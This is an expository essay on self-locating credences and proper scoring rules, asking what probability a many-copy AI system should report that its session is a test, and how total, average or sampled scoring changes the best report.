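# Eliciting Self-Locating Probabilities from AI Systems That Run as Many Copies

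## Self-locating probabilities and scoring rules: the background

A self-locating probability is a degree of belief about who, where or when one is, as opposed to what the world is like. People seldom have to think about such probabilities because they usually know who and where they are, but an AI system may not. A large language model consists of a file of numerical weights, which its developer can load onto thousands of machines and run in many separate conversations, or sessions, at the same time. In some sessions the model works for a real user. In others an engineer has written the user's part, and perhaps created fake files and emails, to see how the model behaves. If the engineer has done this well, nothing in the text of the session reveals that it is a test.

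Now suppose that the engineer asks, inside a session, how probable it is that this session is a test, and the model answers 20%. It is not obvious what the right answer would have been, for one run among many that look the same from the inside. Philosophers have worked on that problem for decades under the heading of self-location, mostly with amnesiacs and duplicated people as their examples. Nor is it obvious that the model's answer matches whatever in the model deserves the name of a belief. For human forecasters, statisticians and economists have a standard remedy, the proper scoring rule: a payment scheme under which a forecaster expects to do best by stating its true degree of belief. Copies disturb that guarantee. (A copy, here, is one of several runs of the same system that have the same evidence and so give the same answer, or the same distribution of answers where the system picks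 its words partly at random.)

### Beliefs about one's own position

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and write it as a number between 0 and 1. On a common view, people have credences in propositions, and a proposition is the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, in which it is true. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, argued that this view leaves out some of what a person can know. In his best-known example, two gods live in the same world and know every proposition that is true there. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Since each already knows every true proposition, the knowledge he lacks cannot be knowledge of a proposition.

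Self-locating beliefs also affect what people do in less fanciful cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) opens with a story by the philosopher John Perry, who followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. He believed all along, correctly, that this shopper was making a mess, but he stopped and fixed the sack in his own trolley only when he came to believe that *he* was making a mess. A bystander could have known every impersonal fact about the spill without feeling any need to check his own trolley.

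Lewis represented beliefs of this kind with centred worlds, a device he took from W. V. Quine. Quine had considered a cat that wants to be on a roof, out of reach of a dog. If a world contains two similar cats, one on the roof and the other in the dog's jaws, the cat's desire is to be the one on the roof, not just for that world to be real. Describing the desire therefore requires marking a position in the world. Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* defines a centred world in the now usual way, as a triple ⟨w, i, t⟩ of a possible world w, an individual i who exists in it, and a time t. A possible world fully describes how things might be, and adding the individual and time gives a full description of a predicament one might be in. A self-locating credence is a credence spread over centred worlds. If two sessions of one model run in the same possible world, one a test and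 the other not, they correspond to two different centred worlds.

*Against Self-Location* (2024) calls uncertainty about one's position *pure* when all the candidate centred worlds belong to the same possible world, and *superficial* when each belongs to a different one. Suppose a model knows that exactly 1,000 sessions open with a certain text and that 50 of them are tests. If it knows all the relevant facts about the world except which of those sessions it is in, its uncertainty is pure. Suppose instead that only one session ever opens with that text, and the model does not know whether an engineer or a customer wrote it. Its uncertainty is then superficial, because it concerns an ordinary matter of fact even if the model expresses it as uncertainty about whether "this session is a test".

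A natural answer for the pure case is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Elga defends the principle behind it, which is that two centred worlds deserve equal credence if they belong to the same possible world and the individuals at their centres cannot tell their situations apart. In the story that gives the paper its title, Dr. Evil is in an impregnable base on the moon. He receives a message saying that a perfect duplicate of him is in a replica of the base, reading the same message, and that the duplicate will be tortured unless he surrenders. Elga's principle implies that Dr. Evil should have credence one half that he is the duplicate, which is reason enough to surrender.

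Elga's argument for the principle runs through a simpler case. Researchers duplicate a sleeping man, Al, and also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads and no influence on the duplication. When Al wakes, says Elga, three things should hold:

1. His credence in heads is 10%.
2. It is still 10% on the supposition that he is Al.
3. It is still 10% on the supposition that *either* he is Al and the coin landed heads *or* he is the duplicate and the coin landed tails.

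It then follows by algebra that his credence in being Al must be one half. Elga grants that the third claim is the controversial one. If a is Al's credence that he is Al, and the coin is independent of who he is, then the probability of heads on the supposition in the third claim is 0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)), which equals 0.1 only when a is one half. Given the rest of the set-up, the third claim is therefore equivalent to the conclusion and needs independent support. Elga supports it with a variant in which the researchers put one of the two men into a coma, the duplicate if the coin lands heads and Al if it lands tails. Elga argues that whoever wakes has learned nothing that bears on the coin, so his credence in heads should stay at 10%.

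The principle applies only to indistinguishable predicaments within the same possible world. Elga rejects as absurd the claim that *all* indistinguishable predicaments deserve equal credence, since everyone would then have to think it as likely as not that they are a brain in a vat. The vat belongs to a different possible world, and how likely that world is must be judged on ordinary evidence. So a session that knows the numbers of tests and real conversations can divide its credence in proportion to those numbers. A session that does not know them needs more than this principle, and the standard example of that situation is Sleeping Beauty.

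### Sleeping Beauty and her duplicate

*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) brought the following puzzle to philosophers' attention. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands Heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands Tails, they wake her on Monday, put her back to sleep with a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this in advance. The puzzle is what her credence in Heads should be when she wakes.

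One answer is 1/2. Beauty knew that the coin was fair and that she would wake up however it landed. Waking up therefore gives her no new information about the coin, so her credence should stay at 1/2. People who give this answer are called halfers.

Thirders say 1/3. If the researchers ran the experiment 100 times, Beauty could expect about 50 wakings after Heads and 100 after Tails. A third of her wakings would follow Heads, and nothing about the present waking sets it apart from the rest. Elga, a thirder, also gives an argument that doesn't depend on repeating the experiment. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed Tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, so she should give "Monday and Tails" and "Tuesday and Tails" equal credence. The researchers could wait until Monday night to toss the coin, since they need the result only on Tuesday. If she learned that it was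 Monday, the toss would still lie ahead, and she should think Heads and Tails equally likely. So she should also give "Monday and Heads" and "Monday and Tails" equal credence. All three credences are therefore equal, and since they add up to 1, each is 1/3.

The problem is hard because it mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, about which possible world is actual (Heads or Tails) and about one's position within that world (Monday or Tuesday, after Tails). Philosophers still dispute which answer is right.

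In the duplicate version, Beauty wakes only on Monday. If the coin lands Tails, the researchers make a perfect duplicate of her, who wakes on Tuesday with all of Beauty's memories and no way to tell that she is not the original. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, describes a simpler variant with no original, in which a machine creates one person after Heads or two people in identical rooms after Tails. These versions are closer to the situation of an AI system, whose sessions run side by side and share no memory, so none has to be erased.

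Armstrong matches each of the two answers to a general principle. Under the self-sampling assumption, an observer should give each possible world the probability an outsider would give it, then reason as if randomly chosen from the observers who exist in that world. Under the self-indication assumption, an observer should reason as if randomly chosen from all the observers who might exist, so a world with twice as many observers gets twice the weight. Self-sampling also requires choosing which observers to count, known as the reference class. Armstrong counts the wakings in the experiment.

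| Beauty's credence on waking | Self-sampling (halfer) | Self-indication (thirder) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday and Heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Monday and Tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tuesday and Tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads, whatever the day | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Monday, whatever the coin | 3/4 | 2/3 |

This becomes a question about tests if the Monday waking is a session with a real user, and an engineer replays the same text as a test only if a coin lands Tails. The halfer's credence that the current session is a test is then 1/4 and the thirder's is 1/3, a small difference. But if the engineer replays the text 99 times after Tails, the halfer's credence is 1/2 × 99/100, or just under 50%, and the thirder's is 99/101, or about 98%, though both reason carefully from the same evidence.

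Lewis expected "very little" to happen to decision theory if centred worlds replaced possible worlds. That seems right for credences at a single moment, since probabilities can be assigned to centred worlds just as they are to ordinary ones. It is harder to say how credences should change over time. Beauty goes to sleep with a credence of 1/2 in Heads, and on Elga's view she should wake with 1/3, although she has made no mistake and has no new information about which world is actual. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a more ordinary case in which the usual rule for learning from evidence fails. The rule never lowers a credence that has reached certainty, but someone who is certain at 11.30 that it is not yet noon should no longer be certain of this at 12.

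### Scoring a stated probability

Nobody can look up a forecaster's credence. What one can do is write down the stated probability, wait for the truth, and give a score. Let x be 1 if the statement turns out true and 0 if it turns out false, and let p be the probability that the forecaster stated. The Brier score is the squared difference,

(x − p)²,

and the logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened: −ln p if the statement was true and −ln(1 − p) if it was false. On both, lower is better. Someone who says 70% gets a Brier score of 0.09 if the statement is true and 0.49 if it is false; the logarithmic scores are about 0.36 and 1.20. The two part company at the extremes. The worst possible Brier score is 1, whereas a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens has an infinite logarithmic score.

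Either score is proper, which means that a single forecaster with credence q has the best expected score when p = q. For the Brier score the proof takes three lines. With probability q the statement is true and the score is (1 − p)²; with probability 1 − q it is false and the score is p². So the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= p² − 2pq + q
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the report. The term before it is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so honesty is the unique best policy, and a misstatement adds the square of its size to the expected penalty. For the logarithmic score, the expected value is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope in p, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = q. The curve bends upwards everywhere, so that point is the minimum.

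The linear score, which is the distance between the report p and the truth, is not proper. It equals 1 − p if the statement is true and p if it is false. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 expects a score of 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest when p = 1. The table gives this forecaster's expected score for four possible reports.

| Report (true credence 0.7) | Linear | Brier | Logarithmic |
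|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

Under the linear score, a forecaster should report 1 if their credence is above one half and 0 if it is below, so the scorer learns only which side of one half the credence is on.

A proper scoring rule can still give only a weak incentive for precision. A forecaster who believes 0.70 and says 0.75 loses only 0.0025 in expected Brier score, which may not be worth the effort of thinking harder. Some proper rules give stronger incentives than others, and Neyman (2024) devotes a chapter of *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* to finding the ones that best reward precise forecasts.

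The Brier formula can also serve as a standard for what to believe, without any payments. Kierland and Monton (2005), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, use its squared difference to define how inaccurate a credence is, and hold that a thinker should aim to keep expected inaccuracy low. They apply the idea to Sleeping Beauty and to her duplicate.

The proof above assumes that there is only one forecaster, who gives one report and receives one score for it. It also assumes that the report has no effect on whether the statement is true, and that the forecaster cares only about the expected score. In ordinary weather forecasting, these assumptions are close enough to the truth that people rarely state them.

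### Calibration

A score can be hard to interpret on its own, so people often ask instead whether a forecaster is calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if 70% of the claims it assigns a probability of 70% turn out to be true, and likewise for every other probability.

A calibrated forecaster can still be nearly useless. Neyman's thesis opens with a disease that 0.1% of people have and a test that is ten times as likely to be positive in people who have it as in people who don't. A positive result should raise a patient's probability of having the disease to about 1%. But a doctor who ignores the test results and tells every patient "0.1%" is perfectly calibrated, because 0.1% of those patients have the disease.

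Two calibrated forecasters can get different scores if one is more informative. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 different transcripts, half of them from tests, and gives each a 50% probability of being a test. The reviewer is calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.25. A sharper colleague gives 90% for 500 of the transcripts, of which 450 are tests, and 10% for the other 500, of which 50 are tests. The colleague is also calibrated, but has a better average score of 0.09 and has told the reader something about each transcript.

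Self-location makes even the definition of calibration ambiguous. Armstrong points out that a well-calibrated estimator who assigns a probability of 1/2 expects to be wrong half the time, and asks how those times should be counted. Over many runs of the Sleeping Beauty experiment, the coin lands Heads in half of the runs, but only a third of the wakings occur in those runs. Beauty is therefore calibrated per run if she always gives Heads a probability of 1/2, and per waking if she always gives it 1/3.

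### Causal and evidential decision theory

A forecaster who considers the score when choosing a report is making a decision, and the two leading accounts of how to make decisions are causal and evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would cause. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by how well things can be expected to go given that one performs it, so it takes into account everything the act is evidence for, including what one's copies do.

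Causal and evidential decision theory agree about most decisions but can disagree when copies are involved. Suppose two copies of the same agent are in separate rooms, each with a left button that pays £1 to whoever presses it and a right button that pays £3 to the copy in the other room. Each copy wants money only for itself and knows that the other will reason exactly as it does. A causal decision theorist presses left, because doing so adds £1 whatever the other copy does. An evidential decision theorist presses right, because it can be confident that the other copy will make the same choice, so it expects £3 from pressing right and only £1 from pressing left. Two causal copies get £1 each and two evidential copies get £3 each, though the causal theorist will reply that neither copy's choice influenced the other's.

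Beauty's two wakings after Tails are related in the same way as the copies in the two rooms, so her choices depend on her decision theory as well as her credence in Heads. Armstrong notes that an evidential decision theorist who reasons by self-sampling generally makes the same decisions as a causal decision theorist who reasons by self-indication. An observer who sees only Beauty's choices therefore cannot work out her credence in Heads.

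## What a scoring rule rewards when many copies give the answer

Beauty's decision theory makes no difference if she fixes her answer in advance. Suppose that on Sunday, before the coin toss, she writes down the probability for Heads that she will give whenever she wakes. Similarly, a developer might fix the answer that every copy of a model will give to a certain question before any session begins. Fixing the number causes every copy's answer, so causal and evidential decision theory agree about which number to choose. There is also no uncertainty yet about which copy one is. Whoever fixes the number needs only the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds and the number of copies in each to work out the best report in advance, meaning the one with the best expected score.

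Armstrong uses the same device and holds that an agent can commit its later copies to a choice as long as they remember the commitment and have the same preferences. People whom a machine creates from nothing had no earlier chance to commit themselves. Armstrong argues that they should choose as if they had, because the history of a decision problem shouldn't affect its solution. If a drug made Beauty forget her whole life before Monday, but not the rules of the experiment, she would have no reason to pay to get those memories back before betting.

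### The weighting formula

Let p(w) be the prior probability of world w, and let x(w) be 1 if the statement in question is true in w and 0 if it is false. Every copy reports the same probability r, and each report earns the score s(r, x(w)), where lower is better. Finally, let m(w) be the scoring weight of w, meaning the number of times that this score counts, on average, if w is the actual world. The expected cost of the report is then

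Σ p(w) m(w) s(r, x(w)),

with the sum running over all worlds. Write M for the sum of all the products p(w)m(w), and define q(w) = p(w)m(w)/M. The expected cost becomes

M × Σ q(w) s(r, x(w)).

The numbers q(w) are never negative and add up to 1, so they are probabilities, and the sum after M is the expected score of a single forecaster with credences q. By definition, a proper rule gives that forecaster the best expected score for reporting q honestly. M does not depend on the report, so the best report in advance is the probability that q gives to the statement. If the copies report probabilities for all the worlds, the best ones are proportional to p(w) times m(w).

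This holds for the Brier score, the logarithmic score and every other proper rule. It also holds for copies that pick their answers partly at random, since no mixture of reports can have a lower expected loss than the best single report. But q equals p only if every world with a positive prior has the same scoring weight. Otherwise the best report overstates the probability of the worlds in which the score counts more often.

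The same formula applies to forecasters without copies when the public judges them only after disasters. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain that if an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, a forecaster does best to multiply each true probability by its weight and rescale the results. In their simulation of 10,000 outcomes, one forecaster knows the mean of the distribution behind each outcome and predicts it, while an "extremist" always predicts that mean plus 2.5. The extremist's average error is about four times as large over all the outcomes (2.51 against 0.64), but smaller on the largest 5% of outcomes (1.16 against 1.35). Copies can have the same effect without anyone singling out dramatic events, because a world with 1,000 copies contributes 1,000 scores to a total.

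### Totals, averages and samples

Suppose that a fair coin decides whether a developer runs one copy or 1,000, and that each copy must report the probability that the coin chose one. Under total scoring, m(w) is the number of copies in w, so the best report in advance is

(½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 1,000) = 1/1,001,

or about 0.1%. Under average scoring, the evaluator divides the sum by the number of copies, every world has a weight of 1, and the best report is 50%. The table gives the expected Brier cost of four possible reports.

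| Report for the one-copy world | Total scoring | Average scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 125.125 | 0.250 |
| 10% | 5.405 | 0.410 |
| 1% | 0.540 | 0.490 |
| 0.1% | 0.500 | 0.499 |

Under total scoring, a report that matches the coin's probability receives about 250 times the penalty of the best report. A copy that reports 0.1% need not be wrong about the coin, because total scoring counts the penalty for a wrong answer 1,000 times when the coin lands the other way.

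Scoring one copy picked at random gives the same expected score as averaging the scores of all the copies, so the best report is again 50%. Halpern's *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (2004) contrasts two ways of betting. If Beauty wins $1 for each correct guess, she earns an average of $1 by always guessing tails and 50 cents by always guessing heads. If the experimenters instead offer the bet at only one of her wakings, which she can't tell apart, either guess earns an average of 50 cents.

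Spot-checking 1% of sessions does not remove the weighting. If every copy has the same 1% chance of being scored, the expected number of scores is 0.01 in the small world and 10 in the large one, so the ratio is still 1,000 and the best report is still 0.1%. The weighting disappears when the same number of copies is scored in every world. A spot-check that stops after scoring one copy reduces the weighting but doesn't remove it. A score is almost certain in the large world and has a 1% chance in the small one, so the ratio is about 100 and the best report is about 1%.

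Averaging also has a problem, because the result depends on what else goes into the average. Armstrong shows this with a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed Tails, which Beauty can buy at each waking. If she adds up the gains of her copies, a price of £x gives her an expected profit of ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x = 1 − 1.5x, so she should pay up to £2/3. If she averages over her copies, the expected profit is ½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x, so she should pay up to £1/2. But if the average also includes many other people she cares about, her limit rises from £1/2 towards £2/3, because the coin hardly changes the total number of people. Similarly, a developer who averages the Brier score over a million unrelated sessions, plus the one or 1,000 copies from the coin toss, is in effect using total scoring again, and the best report is about 0.1%.

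Repeating the experiment has a similar effect. A 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, *Sleeping Beauty: An Accuracy-Based Approach*, considers a Beauty who goes through several rounds, with a new coin toss each time, and can't tell any of her wakings apart. If the scorer averages within each round and then across rounds, her best report for Heads is 1/2 however many rounds there are. If the scorer pools all the wakings into one average, her best report for two rounds is 5/12. (Heads accounts for both wakings if the coin lands Heads twice, one of three if it lands Heads once, and none of four if it lands Tails twice. These outcomes have probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the expected share of Heads wakings is 5/12.) With more rounds, the best report under pooling approaches 1/3. It approaches its limit faster when the two outcomes of the toss produce more unequal numbers of copies. For a coin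 that decides between one copy and 1,000, pooling lowers the best report to 25% with two rounds and to roughly 0.2% with ten.

### Kierland and Monton's calculation

The distinction between totals and averages comes from *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, where Kierland and Monton used it to ask what Beauty should believe. In their first example, Alice has an opinion, at two different times, about a coin that lands heads two thirds of the time. A credence of 1/2 in heads has an expected inaccuracy of 1/4 each time, and a credence of 2/3 has 2/9, so 2/3 is better whether one adds the two inaccuracies or averages them. The choice makes no difference here because Alice has two opinions however the coin lands. It can matter for Beauty, who has one opinion after Heads and two after Tails.

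Let h be her credence in Heads. Her expected total inaccuracy is

½(1 − h)² + ½(h² + h²),

and her expected average inaccuracy is

½(1 − h)² + ½ × ½(h² + h²) = ½(1 − h)² + ½h².

The total is ½ × 4/9 + ½ × 2/9 = 1/3 when h = 1/3, and 1/8 + 1/4 = 3/8 when h = 1/2. The average is ½ × 4/9 + ½ × 1/9 = 5/18 when h = 1/3, and 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4 when h = 1/2.

| Beauty's credence in Heads | Expected total | Expected average |
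|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/18 |
| 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

The best credence overall is the one at which the slope is zero. The slope of the total is −(1 − h) + 2h, which is zero at h = 1/3, and the slope of the average is −(1 − h) + h, which is zero at h = 1/2. The 2025 post extends this result from the Brier score to every strictly proper rule, and the extension also follows from the weighting formula.

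Kierland and Monton give a reason for each goal. One reason to minimise total inaccuracy is that Beauty should care about all her opinions, and after Tails she has two. If she should instead care only about the opinion she has now, she has a reason to minimise the average, because she doesn't know which waking this is and her best estimate of that opinion's inaccuracy is the average over the wakings it might be. Kierland and Monton find neither argument conclusive. They hold that both goals are permissible, so Beauty may rationally answer either 1/3 or 1/2.

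They are stricter about duplicates. They argue that Beauty should want her own beliefs to be accurate, and shouldn't make them less accurate to improve somebody else's. She should therefore minimise the average inaccuracy over the people she might be, and answer 1/2. They also object to what the reasoning behind 1/3 implies. If God creates 999 duplicates after Tails, that reasoning leaves Beauty almost certain of Tails (they put her credence in Heads at 1/1,000, though the exact figure is 1/1,001, counting the original Beauty). Even if the coin had a 90% chance of Heads, her credence in Heads would be below 1%. The same reasoning applies to the hypothesis that the world splits into a billion duplicates of itself every second. Someone who initially gave this a probability of one in a billion billion would be at about 50% after two seconds and practically certain after three. The philosopher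 Frank Arntzenius, who accepts 1/3 for duplicates, told them that he gives the hypothesis a prior of zero. They reply that this is unreasonable, because no testimony, even from God, could then raise the probability.

Builes, in *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, objects to treating the two cases differently. They differ only in whether the two wakings belong to the same person, and Builes holds that rational belief shouldn't depend on personal identity. Builes therefore recommends the average in both, arguing that a thinker should care only about the accuracy of their present beliefs. An analogy from ethics supports this. One world contains three people with welfare of 10, 20 and 30, and another contains two people with 25 each. The first has the higher total, 60 against 50, but a selfish person who did not know who they would be should prefer the second, because its average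 is 25 against 20. The argument is persuasive if one already accepts that only the present moment's accuracy matters, but anyone who thinks Beauty should care about her whole record of opinions will want a reason to give that up.

An evaluator who pays for reports doesn't have to settle this, because the payment scheme fixes the weights. In one of Kierland and Monton's own examples, Beauty and any duplicate will each suffer pain in proportion to the inaccuracy of their credence in Heads. Kierland and Monton think her credence ought to be 1/2, but if she wants as little pain in the world as possible, she has an ethical reason on Sunday to arrange for a credence of 1/3, because the pain of two people adds up.

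The copies need not have identical experiences. Kierland and Monton describe a Beauty who wears blue pyjamas on one day and red on the other, without knowing which colour goes with which day. Seeing blue gives her no evidence about whether it is Monday. A model's sessions may similarly differ in a random serial number unrelated to the coin toss. If an evaluator averages only over sessions with exactly the same text, each group will contain one session, so the evaluator will divide every score by 1, which is total scoring. To get an average, the evaluator has to divide by the number of *all* the copies that the coin toss produced, whatever their serial numbers.

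### Questions about position within a known world

Totals and averages lead to different reports only when the number of copies varies between worlds. Take the earlier case of 1,000 sessions that open with the same text, 50 of them tests. If every copy reports a probability r that its session is a test, the total Brier cost is

50(1 − r)² + 950r².

The total penalty is lowest at r = 50/1,000, or 5%, where it is 47.5. Averaging divides the penalty by 1,000, so the minimum becomes 0.0475, but the best report is still 5%. It also stays at 5% if we score one session picked at random, or score each session with a fixed probability.

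However, every session must be equally likely to be scored for the best report to match the true proportion of tests. An engineer who has complete records of the tests but no access to customers' conversations can score only the tests, and the best report in advance is then 100%, whatever the true proportion. For an engineer who scores all 50 tests and a tenth of the 950 real sessions, the best report is 50/(50 + 95), or about 34%. This is the forecaster's dilemma again, except that scoring depends on the type of session instead of on whether an extreme event occurred. The weighting formula covers such cases if we give a weight to each position within a world as well as to each world.

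Many practical questions mix the two kinds of uncertainty. In the earlier example, a session with a real user always takes place, and after Tails an engineer replays its text 99 times as a test. Under total scoring, the test positions have a total weight of ½ × 99 = 49.5 and the real ones have ½ + ½ = 1, so the best probability to report for "this session is a test" is 49.5/50.5, or 98%. Under average scoring, the weights are ½ × 99/100 = 0.495 and ½ + ½ × 1/100 = 0.505, so the best report is 49.5%. These match the thirder's and the halfer's credences, respectively, but here they differ only because the evaluator totals the scores in one case and averages them in the other.

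The disagreement disappears if the copies can tell where they are. Kierland and Monton note that once Beauty has learned that it is Monday, there is one report to score after Heads and one after Tails, so both methods favour 1/2.

### Bets that compound

Scores can also add up without anyone choosing to total them. In *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder* (Abramowitz, 2025), Beauty starts with some wealth and, each time she wakes, can bet a fraction of her current wealth on the coin at even odds. She must name a fraction rather than a sum because she doesn't know how much money she has when she wakes. If she bets a fraction b on Tails, she ends up with (1 − b) times her starting wealth after Heads. After Tails, she wins twice, and the second bet includes winnings from the first, so she ends up with (1 + b)² times her starting wealth.

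If Beauty wanted the greatest expected wealth, she would stake everything. Abramowitz also allows a bet on Sunday, and with all three bets at their maximum she has an even chance of multiplying her money by eight or losing it all. Her expected wealth is four times what she started with, but if she repeats the experiment she will sooner or later be ruined. Abramowitz argues that she should instead maximise the long-run growth rate of her wealth, a policy known as the Kelly criterion. Over many repetitions, Heads and Tails come up about equally often, so she should look at what one of each does to her wealth:

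(1 − b)(1 + b)².

If an agent stakes a fraction b of its wealth on Tails at even odds each time it wakes, once after Heads and twice after Tails, then one Heads experiment and one Tails experiment together multiply its wealth by (1 − b)(1 + b)². This is greatest at b = 1/3, where it equals 32/27, or growth of about 9% per experiment. For a bet at even odds, the Kelly stake is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, so a stake of 1/3 corresponds to a probability of 2/3 for Tails and 1/3 for Heads. On Sunday the best stake is zero, which corresponds to a probability of 1/2 for each.

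The logarithm shows why this comes out the same as total scoring. Maximising the growth rate means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, which for the bets on waking is

½ ln(1 − b) + ½ × 2 ln(1 + b).

Let r = (1 − b)/2 be the probability of Heads that matches the stake. Then 1 − b = 2r and 1 + b = 2(1 − r), so apart from a constant the expression is ½ ln r + ½ × 2 ln(1 − r), which is the negative of the expected total logarithmic score. The two match because successive bets multiply wealth, the logarithm turns that product into a sum, and the bet made on waking counts twice after Tails.

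Abramowitz concludes that the thirder position is rational and that a halfer who accepts every bet that seems to make her wealth grow can be sure of losing money. For example, she would accept a Sunday bet that doubles her wealth after Tails and costs her just over a third of it after Heads. On waking, she would accept a bet that adds half to her wealth after Heads and takes just under a third after Tails. She ends up with slightly less than she started with after Heads, and about eight ninths of it after Tails. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the waking bet being settled twice after Tails. If a bookmaker settled it only once, staking a fraction b of her wealth at even odds would multiply her wealth by (1 − b)(1 + b) over one Heads and one Tails. This is greatest when she stakes nothing, so the same Kelly criterion would make her bet like a halfer.

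A cautious attitude to money generally changes the weighting, though compounding is a special case in which it doesn't. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explains that the classic theory of proper scoring assumes forecasters are risk-neutral, meaning that they value every extra pound equally. For a single forecaster who isn't, the known correction is to choose payments whose *utility* to the forecaster equals a proper score. This correction doesn't carry over to copies that pool their earnings. Suppose the utility of a sum of money is its square root, so the evaluator pays each copy the square of its score. Then 1,000 copies earn 1,000 times as much as one, but the utility of that sum is only about 32 times as great. The effective weight is therefore about 32, and in the case of one or 1,000 copies, the best report for the one-copy world is about 3%.

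### What an evaluator must know to undo the weighting

Given a report that someone chose in advance to suit a known scheme, an evaluator can work backwards. Since the report is proportional to p(w)m(w), dividing it by m(w) and rescaling gives the prior probabilities. If the question has only two answers, with one scoring weight for each, it is easiest to use odds:

prior odds = reported odds × (weight if false / weight if true).

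A report of 1/3 for Heads means odds of 1 to 2. The weights are 1 if Heads is true and 2 if it is false, so dividing the odds by the weights gives prior odds of 1 to 1, or a prior probability of 1/2.

To recover the prior from a report, the evaluator must know the relative weights of all the worlds that the question distinguishes, including those that didn't occur. Counting the copies that actually ran is therefore not enough. The evaluator must also use the weights that the person who chose the report had in mind. If that person expected 1,000 copies after Tails and the evaluator believes the plan was for 500, a prior of 1/2 for Heads will look like 1/3.

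Correcting a report also magnifies small errors in it. In the case of one or 1,000 copies, a report of 0.1% corrects to 50% and a report of 0.2% corrects to 67%. Yet under total scoring, the second report's expected Brier score is worse by only about 0.0005, so whoever chooses the report has little reason to get it right. Building the correction into the score is safer. If the evaluator divides each score by the number of copies, they need to know only how many copies ran in the actual world, which they can find out afterwards. If they score a single copy instead, they need only make sure that exactly one is scored in every world, and that it is chosen at random if the question concerns the copy's position. Either way, whoever chooses the report must know in advance that the evaluator will score it this way.

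If the copies' scores must be summed, the evaluator can instead use the "conditional likelihood score" described by Lerch and colleagues, which is weighted but still proper. In effect, the evaluator multiplies each stated probability by its world's weight, rescales the results to sum to 1, and applies the logarithmic score. If one possible world has one copy and the other has 1,000, a stated 50% for the one-copy world becomes about 0.1%. Since 0.1% gives the lowest total penalty, the best probability to state is 50%. This method again requires the weights of all the worlds.

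A world in which nobody receives a score has zero weight, so the best report gives it probability zero whatever its prior. No method can recover the prior from these reports, since that would require dividing by zero. An evaluator who wants to know how likely it was that no copies would run needs a source other than the scored copies.

An evaluator should correct a report for total scoring only if total scoring distorted it. Copies that choose their reports individually may weight the worlds differently, and a model may state what it believes regardless of its score. If a model that does this gives the one-copy world 50%, the correction changes its answer to 99.9%.

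## When the number of copies is unknown

A developer who fixes a report in advance can also control, or at least estimate, how many copies will give it. A copy that has to work out its own answer inside a session has only the text of the session and whatever the model learned in training, which ended before any of these sessions began. Only the developer's logs could show how many other sessions contain the same text, and even the logs may be incomplete, because strangers can run the model on their own machines if the developer has published the weights. An engineer may also replay a real conversation from the logs as a test a year later.

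The copy needs to know how many runs share its evidence, which may be far fewer than all the runs of the model. Millions of sessions may open with "Hello", but a question about a particular forty-page contract has probably come up only once, unless an engineer has replayed it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that someone who copies an AI agent can copy just the weights, the weights and the developer's standing instructions, or the whole conversation so far. Only copying the whole conversation guarantees that the new run starts with the same evidence as the old one.

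Runs that start identically can also diverge. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) let models reason for a while, split each run into independent continuations, and compared the beliefs inferred from the continuations' answers. The beliefs changed meaningfully during reasoning, so a copy may agree with fewer other runs late in its reasoning than at the start.

### What counts as one reporter

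Even complete logs would not settle the number of copies, because someone has to decide what to count. *How to Count AIs* imagines an agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to tune a computer network, and asks whether that makes one agent or seventeen. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, call this the individuation problem, the question of which of a language model's processes and outputs belong to the same mind. They note that it arises even for people who regard a model's beliefs as a useful fiction.

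*What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, argues that users talk to virtual entities bound to the memory thread of a conversation. On this view there is one reporter per conversation, even if the provider switches to a different model halfway through. If the reporter were the model itself, meaning its architecture and weights, there would be only one, however many sessions were running. Chalmers rejects this view, partly because a model behaves too differently in different conversations to have one coherent set of beliefs. Counting machines works no better, because a provider may process successive turns of a conversation in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip can handle several conversations at once.

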